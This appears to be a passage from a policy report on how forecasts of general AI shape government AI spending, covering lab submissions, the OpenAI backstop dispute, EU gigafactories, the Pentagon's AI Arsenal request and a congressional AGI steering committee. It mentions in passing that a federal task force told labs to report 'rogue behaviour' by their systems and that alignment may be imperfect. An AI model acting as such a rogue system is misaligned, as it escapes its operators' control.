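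Anthropic's March submission had been more urgent. It proposed a national target to "build 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027", and projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then, more than the largest American nuclear plant can produce. Anthropic, which sells AI that processes text and images, also urged federal agencies to find every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, and asked for money for "substantial AI acquisitions" in the President's budget.

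Anthropic expressed its forecast with varying confidence. In its public summary of the submission, it predicted that powerful AI "will emerge" by early 2027. In the submission itself, it wrote that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated flatly that somebody would build it during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. An official who reads only the summary would plan for an earlier and more certain date than the submission supports.

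Anthropic also pushed back its power forecasts. By July it expected one model to need two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, and it had moved the 50-gigawatt total to 2028. This one-year delay in four months is small compared with the disagreement among outside forecasters. *Build AI in America* cites estimates of worldwide AI power demand in 2028 that range from 14–19 gigawatts, in a 2023 forecast, to 117 gigawatts, in a later one from RAND.

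OpenAI asked for more power without giving a date for general AI. In his letter, Lehane proposed that the United States add 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. China added 429 gigawatts in 2024, and the United States added 51. Much of the Chinese total was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than plants that run all day. General AI appears once in the covering letter, in a sentence about OpenAI's mission. The only deadline is 2030, the year by which China aims to lead the world in AI. OpenAI therefore combined an argument about scarce power with one about the race with China, and neither needed a forecast of general AI.

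Much of the scarcity argument would still hold if general AI were not expected until 2046, because companies train and sell AI models whether or not the models are general. The private sector has also been more willing to build than the 2025 documents implied. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 check of Aschenbrenner's predictions, reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single planned data centre and that the American pipeline held over 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity. These plans confirm the demand but weaken the claim that only the state can get companies to build in time.

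High prices usually end shortages by attracting new suppliers, so a government that reserves capacity at the height of a boom may pay the highest price when it has the least need to reserve. Anthropic countered that suppliers were holding back from expanding. It proposed federal loan guarantees for makers of transformers and circuit breakers who were "wary of growing capacity owing to concerns that AI's surging power needs might flag". It also suggested that the government promise to buy grid equipment whenever prices fell below a certain level.

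Both proposals would cost the public most if the AI companies' forecast proved wrong. Suppose the government guarantees a $1 billion loan to a transformer factory. If AI demand keeps growing, the factory repays the loan and the guarantee costs nothing. If demand collapses, the factory fails. If its assets then sell for $400 million, the government owes the lender the other $600 million. The government would be betting on the forecast, but the labs that made it would have nothing at stake in the loan. A lab that was sure of its forecast could sign a long-term contract with the factory instead.

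A guarantee for electrical transformers could still benefit the public if the AI boom ended, because anyone replacing an old grid can use them. That defence is much weaker for AI servers, which have few other uses.

### The backstop dispute

Who should bear this risk became a public argument in November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as adding that this would "really drop the cost of the financing". A guarantee would do so because lenders charge less interest when someone else covers their losses. On $10 billion of debt, a rate two percentage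 points lower would save the borrower $200 million a year.

Friar withdrew the remark the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and wrote to Sacks and another White House official in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 18 November. She wrote that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, and she suspected the company of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the state would have to rescue it. She also cited a March letter in which OpenAI had requested tax "credits, loans, and other vehicles the US government can direct".

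Warren said that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres. Lehane's October letter does not quite support this. In it, he asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees to expand industrial base capacity", and gave as examples transformers, cables, metals and semiconductor inputs, which other companies make. But he also asked Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres. The credit was worth 35 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Friar's denial was accurate about guarantees, but OpenAI did want public money for data centres.

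The credit could have cost far more than a guarantee. In its letter, OpenAI said it planned to invest over $400 billion in three years. A 35 per cent credit on $400 billion would have been worth $140 billion, though the true figure would have been lower because some of the spending would not have qualified. Still, a tax credit costs the public money even if everything goes to plan and gives it no share in the result, whereas a guarantee costs money only if the borrower fails.

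Sacks also justified refusing a bailout by saying that "if one fails, others will take its place". This answers Warren's worry without giving up the race argument, since America can win the race even if one of its companies goes bankrupt. His reasoning would be less convincing if investors lost faith in general AI, because several labs might then run out of money at once.

### Insurance

The insurance argument does not depend on a particular arrival date, because officials can believe that general AI is probably decades away and still think that a small chance of early arrival is worth preparing for. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and RAND Europe both hold that being under-prepared is the greater danger.

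A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Preparation that costs *C* is worth buying if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that general AI arrives while the preparation is still useful, *L* is the loss to an unprepared country, and *r* is the share of that loss which the preparation would prevent. With invented figures of 5 per cent, £200 billion and 10 per cent, a government could spend up to £1 billion. A sceptical minister who cut the probability to 1 per cent could still justify £200 million.

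Some of Anthropic's requests in March fit this argument well. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build a team that could test models for national security risks, and give that team secure computing facilities. Such a team would be useful long before general AI. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it was selling at the time, had already shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development.

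Aschenbrenner's account of Covid supports low-cost preparation more than it supports the trillions of dollars in spending he envisions. Congress approved money within weeks once the danger was obvious. Masks, tests and trained staff took much longer to obtain, and arranging them beforehand would have cost little. If general AI were certain to arrive in 2046, a government could wait fifteen years or more to buy accelerators, but its AI testing team would still have plenty of work.

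The argument can justify almost anything, because even a tiny probability seems to support unlimited spending if the possible loss or gain is large enough. AI Now calls general AI "the argument to end all other arguments" and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He argued that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI offered the best chance of solving it.

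The formula partly resolves this, because a huge *L* cannot justify spending with an *r* near zero. A national supercomputer for university researchers may be a good purchase, but it would prevent very little of the harm if another country's general AI put millions of people out of work. Officials who cite the size of the change have usually not yet said what their purchase would do about it.

### How a promise raises the money that makes it believable

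Ministers hear these arguments while seeing signs that other people already believe the forecast. Sociologists have studied how such shared expectations affect investment. Jens Beckert argues that investors who cannot know the future act on a story about it as if it were true. Harro van Lente found that once enough people share such a story, they fund and build according to it, which makes the story more plausible.

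Belsunces Gonçalves applies these ideas to general AI. A company describes a technology that does not yet exist, and investors who cannot check the description decide whether to back it. Their money pays for researchers, chips and buildings, which outsiders treat as evidence that the technology is coming. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. In 2025 a funding round of up to $40 billion, partly for research on general AI, valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Rivals and governments see figures like these and worry about missing out.

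The promise of general AI is easier to sustain because it is vague. The paper contrasts general-purpose technologies with narrowly defined ones such as a new kind of insulin, which everyone can see either works or fails. A company that promises general AI can change the product, the definition or the date without giving up the promise.

Aschenbrenner's essay also helped him raise money for the hedge fund he later started, which Fortune put at $1.5 billion in October 2025. Investors were betting partly on his forecast, and the fund's size then gave other people a reason to take the forecast seriously.

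A similar loop occurred in Washington in 2025. In March the labs sent the White House recommendations for its AI Action Plan. When the plan came out in July, Anthropic said that many of its recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission. In his October letter, Lehane praised the plan for recognising how critical AI was to the national interest, then asked for tax credits and loans. The administration may have held these views before any company wrote to it, but by October OpenAI could cite government policy in support of requests similar to those the industry had made in the spring.

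None of this shows that the forecast is wrong. Investors would have behaved much the same way if general AI really were close. Their money can also help make the forecast come true by paying for compute that improves models. A country that ignored every warning from a company with something to sell would also have ignored some accurate ones.

The critics' evidence is also old. AI Now relied on a survey published in March 2025 in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general AI. The researchers may still be right, but they answered more than a year before October 2026, when, according to Patel, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof is better evidence than a funding round because mathematicians can check it whatever they believe about general AI.

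## How national strategies use the expectation

A national strategy usually mixes several of these arguments, and a minister can sign it without deciding which of them justifies the spending. Changing the forecast date also works as a test of whole strategies. The forecast is decisive if expecting general AI ten years later would change the amount, timing or design of the spending.

A ten-year delay in general AI is a useful case to consider because accelerators bought today would be obsolete well before it arrived, whereas a two-year delay might only briefly postpone a finished data centre's main use. Suppose a ministry plans to spend £900 million on 30,000 accelerators by 2028 (invented figures). If it is buying them because its universities get three times as many requests for computing time as they can meet, a ten-year delay doesn't change the plan. If it wants to train its own general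 AI before a rival does, the purchase date depends on the forecast, since with a ten-year delay it should wait for a later generation of chips. The design may also depend on the forecast, because training a single huge model works best with all the chips on one site, but universities could share chips spread across ten.

The test sorts strategies into four groups. Some strategies state a forecast of general AI, and their spending depends on it. Others state a forecast but would spend the same money in the same way without it. A third group doesn't mention general AI but has a scale or deadline that makes little sense unless somebody expected it soon. In the rest, general AI plays no part.

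### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission openly forecast general AI in the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, but even before the plan was published, general AI was only one intended use of the gigafactories. Capacity's *Inside Brussels' blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, based on a draft, described them as sites for frontier models in general, "including those edging towards" general AI.

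The Commission also gave reasons that do not depend on when general AI arrives. The version of the plan sent to national parliaments opens by calling for speed because industry had only just begun to adopt AI. The Commission's summary calls AI essential for Europe's security and for protecting its democracy. Its published answers to questions about the plan do not mention general AI, and present the gigafactories as part of a drive to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The Commission could have given all of these reasons even if it had expected general AI in the 2040s. It could also have planned sites of the same size, provided that companies went on training larger models.

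Later events support this reading. The Commission first proposed up to five gigafactories, with €20 billion of investment. The Council then left general AI out of the law, removing a forecast that had helped to justify the plan, but the tender that opened in July 2026 provided for seven gigafactories and about €30 billion.

Comparing the plan with the law is close to an experiment, but other things changed between them. AI improved a great deal, and some negotiators may have believed in general AI more firmly in 2026 than the Commission had in 2025. They may simply have thought the phrase did not belong in a regulation. Still, on the published evidence, the forecast did not shape the policy.

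### The same plan without the forecast

The EU also spends heavily on AI computing that nobody has tied to general AI, which makes it a useful control. Its AI Factories grew out of a network of public supercomputers and serve universities, start-ups and smaller companies in fields such as health, manufacturing and climate research. The Commission budgeted €10 billion for them from 2021 to 2027 and expected at least 13 to be running by 2026. That spending period began a year after Metaculus users forecast general AI for about 2070.

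The Commission therefore did not need to believe that general AI was imminent to spend €10 billion on computing through the AI Factories. The main change with the gigafactories was that spending became more concentrated. Total spending doubled, but average spending per planned site rose about fivefold, from about €0.8 billion for the AI Factories to €4 billion for the gigafactories. A forecast that one model will soon need an enormous amount of compute could explain that concentration, even if it does not predict general AI.

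A third measure in the same plan, the Cloud and AI Development Act, has a target based on expected customer demand. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to have enough for businesses and public administrations by 2035. The target could be wrong if the Commission misjudges how much computing European firms will buy, but the date general AI arrives would matter only if it changed that demand.

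### Races, trends and targets

According to Ford (2025), the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race*, treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. In the preamble, President Trump wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in Carvao, 2025), but he gave no date for them.

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as a race but does not define winning. Its urgency implies a forecast that general AI is near if winning means building it first, but not if winning means selling the most chips and software. The plan covers worker retraining, semiconductor manufacturing, cybersecurity and tests of models for biological risks, and a president who expected general AI in 2045 could sensibly have ordered all of these measures. Only the urgency might reflect an expectation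 of imminent general AI, and the text does not settle whether it does.

The Pentagon has been more explicit about the need for speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the defence department, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's view in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its operators intend.

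Hegseth could want speed whether or not he expects general AI soon, because an enemy can use today's AI for targeting and intelligence. A short timeline might even weaken his argument, because imperfect alignment does more damage in a more capable system.

Deadlines can be evidence of what officials expect when they do not state it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Congress had set a much slower timetable for checking those models. Under section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard assessment method and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that labs release new frontier models many times a year. Legislators who took seriously Anthropic's forecast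 of powerful AI by early 2027 would probably not have chosen 2028, which suggests that Congress either expected a later date or did not have one in mind.

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government in January 2025. He noted that developers had trained the frontier models of 2024 with about 10,000 times more compute than those of 2019, and he thought similar growth was likely by 2029. If progress continued, he expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by then.

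Clifford also recommended that Britain expand its public research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. That figure does not follow from the trend. If compute for frontier training grows 10,000-fold over roughly the same period, British public computing shrinks about 500-fold relative to it, so he cannot have been trying to keep public machines level with the frontier labs. Twentyfold growth suits a country that wants its researchers to have enough chips, which they will want whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2040.

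In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's leadership included the programme in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Officials can try to meet these targets with existing models, so a ten-year delay in general AI would not require changing them.

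South Korean President Lee Jae-myung's government asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026, about three times the 2025 amount. It also pays Korean teams to build their own large models that aim to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign ones, and drops the weakest teams at regular reviews.

Korea's target is set relative to progress abroad, so the standard rises if that progress speeds up, and catching up costs less if it stalls. Korean ministers therefore do not need their own forecast of general AI, but they have tied their budget to the pace of American and Chinese labs, whose managers do have such forecasts.

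### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of super intelligence, which covers whatever an existing law already calls AI. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. In legal terms, the order therefore makes no forecast about AI, though its title, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), could be read as a very bold one.

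Trump chose the term "super intelligence" after a poll on his own social network, where it won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, found no other consultation in the order. The copy of the order Trump posted carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of which benefit if governments think their products are close to superintelligence.

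The order did not move any money when it took effect. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) says that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, announced that its programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted" (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The order therefore completely fails the test for a decisive forecast, since the amounts, dates and designs did not change.

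A legal definition of super intelligence could still affect spending later. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress, including possible changes to the legal definition of AI. The law firm Wiley Rein expects the proposals to affect the laws that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress adopted a narrow definition, some existing programmes might no longer fit the law that funds them. If it adopted today's wording under a new name, little else would change.

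The labels will make American documents harder to interpret. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission through *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The mission gives scientists a shared platform built on the national laboratories' supercomputers. Giella reports that the Department of Energy now describes new awards under it as advancing the frontiers of "Super Intelligence for science", although half of the 12 projects it lists still have "AI" in their names. The new description is no evidence that the department expects superintelligence, so counting mentions of the word after September 2026 is not a reliable way to measure how far Washington believes in the forecast.

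Congress may not follow the new usage. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would reserve the term for models that have reached or are close to superintelligence. The same programme could then appear as "SI" in a department's budget request and as "AI" in the law that funds it.

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its job includes implementing an accord with six frontier AI developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The Force adopted its charter in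 mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Coordination, standards and incident reports are not purchases, so the test barely applies to them. They do show that the administration takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously enough to make its intelligence chief responsible for addressing them.

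### The committee that must study general AI

Among the American documents that have become law, general AI matters most in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual act in which Congress sets defence policy. The section has almost no money attached. It became law on 18 December 2025 and required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

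Senator Mike Rounds had proposed it in July 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress changed the name but kept general AI in the duties. Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. They must:

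- write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach general AI;
- analyse the technologies that could lead to general AI, from agents to chips modelled on the brain, "across multiple time horizons";
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing general AI, and how to defend against them;
- draw up a strategy for the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, including how people can override it, what money, staff and infrastructure it needs, and measurable goals to guide budgets.

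Congress was right to ask for several time horizons, because the committee could then recommend, say, cheap tests now and larger purchases only if certain abilities appear, rather than being pushed to accept or reject a single forecast. Senator Jim Banks took the same approach in a March 2026 letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be rapid or slow, and advised the department to prepare for a range of possibilities. He wanted the committee to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models, and to ask whether AI that improves AI research could give one side a lasting lead.

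Congress did not define general AI, so the committee can make it look near or distant by choosing a definition. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, offered one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the next defence bill. The amendment defines general AI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber attack, persuasion, research and self-improvement. It would also have the Pentagon define tiers of general AI and use them when writing its requirements for programmes and purchases. That would connect the forecast directly to procurement, since a contract could depend on which tier a model had reached.

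The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project depended on the forecast of general AI, because the programme would have had no purpose without general AI. Harrigan's 2026 amendment asked the Pentagon only to assess the value of a central, highly secure project of its own.

The expectation of imminent general AI probably determined the committee's timetable. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and shuts down on 31 December 2027. Legislators who expected general AI around 2040 would have had little reason to ask for a complete policy within fourteen months, or to close the committee long before the technology appeared. But Congress often gives such committees short terms, so this evidence is only suggestive.

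Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, and no public report of a meeting had appeared by early December. That may mean little, because the act does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days of his letter, or by early May.

Even if the committee had been on schedule, it might have met only three or four times before reporting, because it is required to meet only once every three months. It also has to borrow its staff and budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may satisfy Congress with a report and put off resolving difficult disagreements. One member is the Pentagon's chief AI officer, whose office has just changed its name. Vincent found that the office's website now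 lists only two officials, and an anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty.

The public may therefore first learn of the committee's work from its report, whose unclassified part the Pentagon must publish. The report is due around the time presidents normally send Congress their budget request, and the department will have largely settled its part of that request by then. The findings could still influence Congress when it writes the defence act later in 2027. But if Anthropic's forecast is right, general AI will arrive at about the same time as the Pentagon's first policy on it.

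### How the documents compare

| Document | How general AI appears | What a ten-year delay would change |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Stated as the goal | The whole programme |
| EU gigafactories, 2025 | Stated as a reason | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Factories | Absent | Nothing |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Possibly implied by a "race" | Unclear; perhaps the hurry |
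| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Implied by a trend to 2029 | Little |
| China's AI Plus plan, 2025 | No role in the targets | Nothing |
| South Korea's AI budget and model programme | No role in the targets | Nothing directly |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Possibly implied by the stress on speed | Little |
| Super intelligence order, 2026 | A new name for existing AI | Nothing |
| Section 1535 committee | Stated as a subject of study | Probably the deadlines |

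The forecast seems decisive in only two of the documents, one a recommendation to Congress and the other concerning a committee without a budget. Where governments have committed billions, the documents either mention general AI only as rhetoric or don't mention it at all. These are a few prominent documents, not a random sample, and others, such as a defence ministry's classified plans, could look quite different.

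### What a strategy's text cannot prove

A government can believe a forecast without including it in its national strategy. China's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, yet the AI Plus targets two years later were about adoption. Europe's plan named no year for human-level AI, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen named one in a speech a month later. Ministers may prefer to write about sovereignty because it doesn't commit them to a date that could prove wrong.

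A forecast may influence spending even when the officials who cite it do not believe it. For example, a finance minister might doubt a €20 billion programme until a colleague reads out the line about machines that match human abilities. The forecast would then have secured cabinet approval, even though the engineers would have designed the same data centres without it. A reader of the published plan could see that the forecast had not changed the design, but not that it had won the funding. Only minutes, dated drafts and early costings could reveal that, and governments seldom publish them while they are still spending the money.

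Comparing spending over time does not show whether forecasts of general AI drive it. Forecast timelines have become much shorter since 2020 while public spending on AI has risen, but AI products also became far more useful in those years, which would have raised spending by itself. A better check would be whether any government slowed its purchases after forecasters moved their predicted dates later, as Kokotajlo did in late 2025.

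Judgments about whether a strategy relies on an expectation of imminent general AI are least reliable when the strategy seems urgent but doesn't mention general AI, because the reader is inferring the forecast from the urgency. Ministries also hurry because an election is coming, because unspent money returns to the treasury at the end of the year, or because a new grid connection takes longer than a parliamentary term.

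## Buying computers outright: the United States and Britain

Ministers can mention general AI in a strategy without deciding how many computers it will take, but officials must give a sum for each purchase in a budget request, and legislators can refuse to fund it. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing, more than all the public and private money planned for Europe's seven gigafactories. By early December Congress had provided none of it.

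### How the Pentagon's figures fit together

Reporters gave very different sizes for the request. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* put it at $29.5 billion, for an "AI Arsenal initiative" of secure data centres and the machines inside them. The military news site Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a line with no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and took that for the whole programme. Both figures are correct, but each is only part of the request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has three lines under the same programme title:

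| Budget line | Who would spend it | Kind of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD | Office of the Secretary | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operations | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

The largest amount, $12.3 billion, is easy to miss because the name of its budget line doesn't mention AI. It is operating money, so it would not appear in the list of procurement lines that Defence Blog used. The same budget line holds a separate $1 billion for an investment fund.

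DefenseScoop used "AI Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion initiative, but the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), a companion volume, uses it for the whole $46 billion. The $46 billion is nearly four-fifths of the $58.5 billion that the department wants for AI and for the command systems that link its forces. The rest includes $6.8 billion to put AI into weapons, equipment and office systems and $2.2 billion for research.

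At most $33.7 billion of the $46 billion, or 73 per cent, would go to outright purchases, because operating money usually pays for services, rent and staff, and the department plans to invest in some facilities that contractors own and run. The $33.7 billion includes buildings as well as chips.

All of the $46 billion depends on a reconciliation bill. Congress funds most of the Pentagon through annual appropriations, which in practice need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a spending law by simple majority, so Republicans could pass one without Democratic votes. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion through annual appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, and it put the entire AI Arsenal in the reconciliation request.

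Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave three reasons for using reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). The department would have more freedom over when to commit the money, it had chosen items that were "kind of a one-time plus up", and some of the technology, such as missile defence and autonomous weapons, was changing quickly. The last reason also applies to accelerators, because a buyer with several years to spend the money can wait for better chips.

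The "one-time" argument suits buildings much better than accelerators. Officials told Congress that the money would pay for an "initial fleet" of accelerators. If those last about five years, the department will need another large sum to replace them in the early 2030s, which a single payment does not cover.

### Why the department said it needed them

In its budget overview, the Department of War argued mainly on grounds of efficiency. It wrote that its offices buy small, disconnected clusters of accelerators whenever they need them, which it called "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". It argued that one government-owned system would avoid duplication and get better prices. The money would pay for central infrastructure, regional centres near military commands in America and abroad, and computers in containers that troops could take into the field.

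The Department of War also used the race argument, presenting the Arsenal as a way "to win the AI arms race" and give the military and the intelligence agencies a permanent advantage. It did not say what winning would mean. A Pentagon official gave DefenseScoop another reason, that the White House's AI Action Plan "outlines the importance of establishing robust AI infrastructure". That explains why the department felt entitled to ask, but the plan does not specify how much to buy.

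Present military uses get the most detail. Hegseth (2026), in *Statement by Peter B. Hegseth, Secretary of War*, told senators on 30 April that the department was giving troops and civilian staff commercial AI tools for routine work and running "Pace Setting Projects", in which military commands develop systems directly with technology companies. According to the budget overview, those projects include work on cyber operations, intelligence reports and equipment maintenance.

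The passages that justify the Arsenal do not mention general AI. If general AI were ten years further away, the department would still have scattered clusters to combine and staff who use AI every day, so the forecast is not decisive, judging by the published reasons.

Those reasons do not explain the amount, though. Suppose the Pentagon has ten separate clusters of 1,000 accelerators, each busy 40 per cent of the time (invented figures). Together they do the work of 4,000 accelerators running constantly. A single shared cluster of 5,000, busy 80 per cent of the time, could do the same work. Efficiency alone would therefore be a reason to own fewer accelerators, so if the department needs $46 billion, it must expect demand to grow enormously. It refers to "accelerating mission demands" but does not quantify them.

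The regional centres are to support a "strategic training core", which the department would not need if it only wanted to run models that companies had already trained. It may want to adapt commercial models using classified data, which takes far less compute than training a frontier model. But an official who privately expected general AI by 2030 and wanted the state to be able to build it would ask for something similar, and nothing in the public documents rules out that motive.

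The construction plan risks leaving accelerators idle, whatever the reason for the plan. Officials quoted by DefenseScoop want "concurrent construction" of secure data centres at several sites, along with the purchase and installation of the first accelerators. That is the fastest way to get a working system if everything goes to schedule. But if a building is a year late, accelerators that have already arrived will spend a year of their short useful life in storage. Ordering them in batches as each building nears completion would avoid most of this loss but would be somewhat slower.

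### What Congress had done by December 2026

Both chambers must agree a budget resolution before reconciliation can proceed. In July the House passed one that allowed $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the administration had requested, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026). The Senate's draft had the same figure, but senators postponed the vote until after their August recess. Defense One (2026) reported that the smaller bill would mainly pay for replacement munitions and other needs arising from the war with Iran. The AI Arsenal would have taken more than three-quarters of the $60 billion.

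The annual bills did not secure the Arsenal's funding over the summer. By August three of the four committees responsible for defence had published their versions, and none dealt with the $350 billion, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). Congress then passed a stopgap law that froze Pentagon spending at existing levels until 11 December, as Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*. Under such a law the Pentagon cannot start new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, so a programme with no money in 2026 gets none while the freeze lasts.

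The fourth committee, Senate Appropriations, published its bill in November. *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary annual funding. The committee's main examples of what moves are munitions, the Golden Dome missile defence system, F-35 fighters and drones. Golden Dome and the F-35 account for about $15 billion, and the bill also has $40.6 billion for multi-year munitions contracts. If most of that munitions money came from the reconciliation request, the transfer could cover only a small part of the Arsenal.

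The committee's reasoning also counts against the way the Pentagon asked for the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that progress in areas such as munitions and drones depends on steady annual increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. The same reasoning applies to computers, because they need replacing every few years.

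On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). He expected the final defence budget to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion the administration wanted. The annual defence policy bill was still before Congress in early December, but it authorises spending and does not provide the money.

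Congress has not voted on whether the Pentagon should have an AI Arsenal. The project stalled because the administration attached it to a bill that lacked support for other reasons, including the unpopular war and the approaching midterm elections. The stall is therefore not evidence that legislators examined a forecast of AI demand and rejected it. They did, however, give priority to munitions that the military was already running short of, and found ordinary funding for them.

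The delay may even save some money. If Congress pays for the Arsenal in 2028, the department can buy newer accelerators that do more work for the same price. But it would go a year or more without them, which matters a great deal if demand is growing as fast as the Pentagon suggests.

### The Energy Department and the frontier labs

The US Energy Department has obtained AI computers without paying the full price. In October 2025 it announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice would have 100,000 accelerators, the scale of a European gigafactory, and Equinox would have 10,000. The same week it announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, worth about $1 billion in public and private money, to build Lux, due in early 2026, and Discovery, due in 2028, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

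Under these partnerships, the companies provide the machines and much of the capital, the department hosts them, and both sides use the computing time. The companies therefore lose money too if nobody needs the machines. But the government does not control all of the capacity at a site it owns, which could matter in an emergency.

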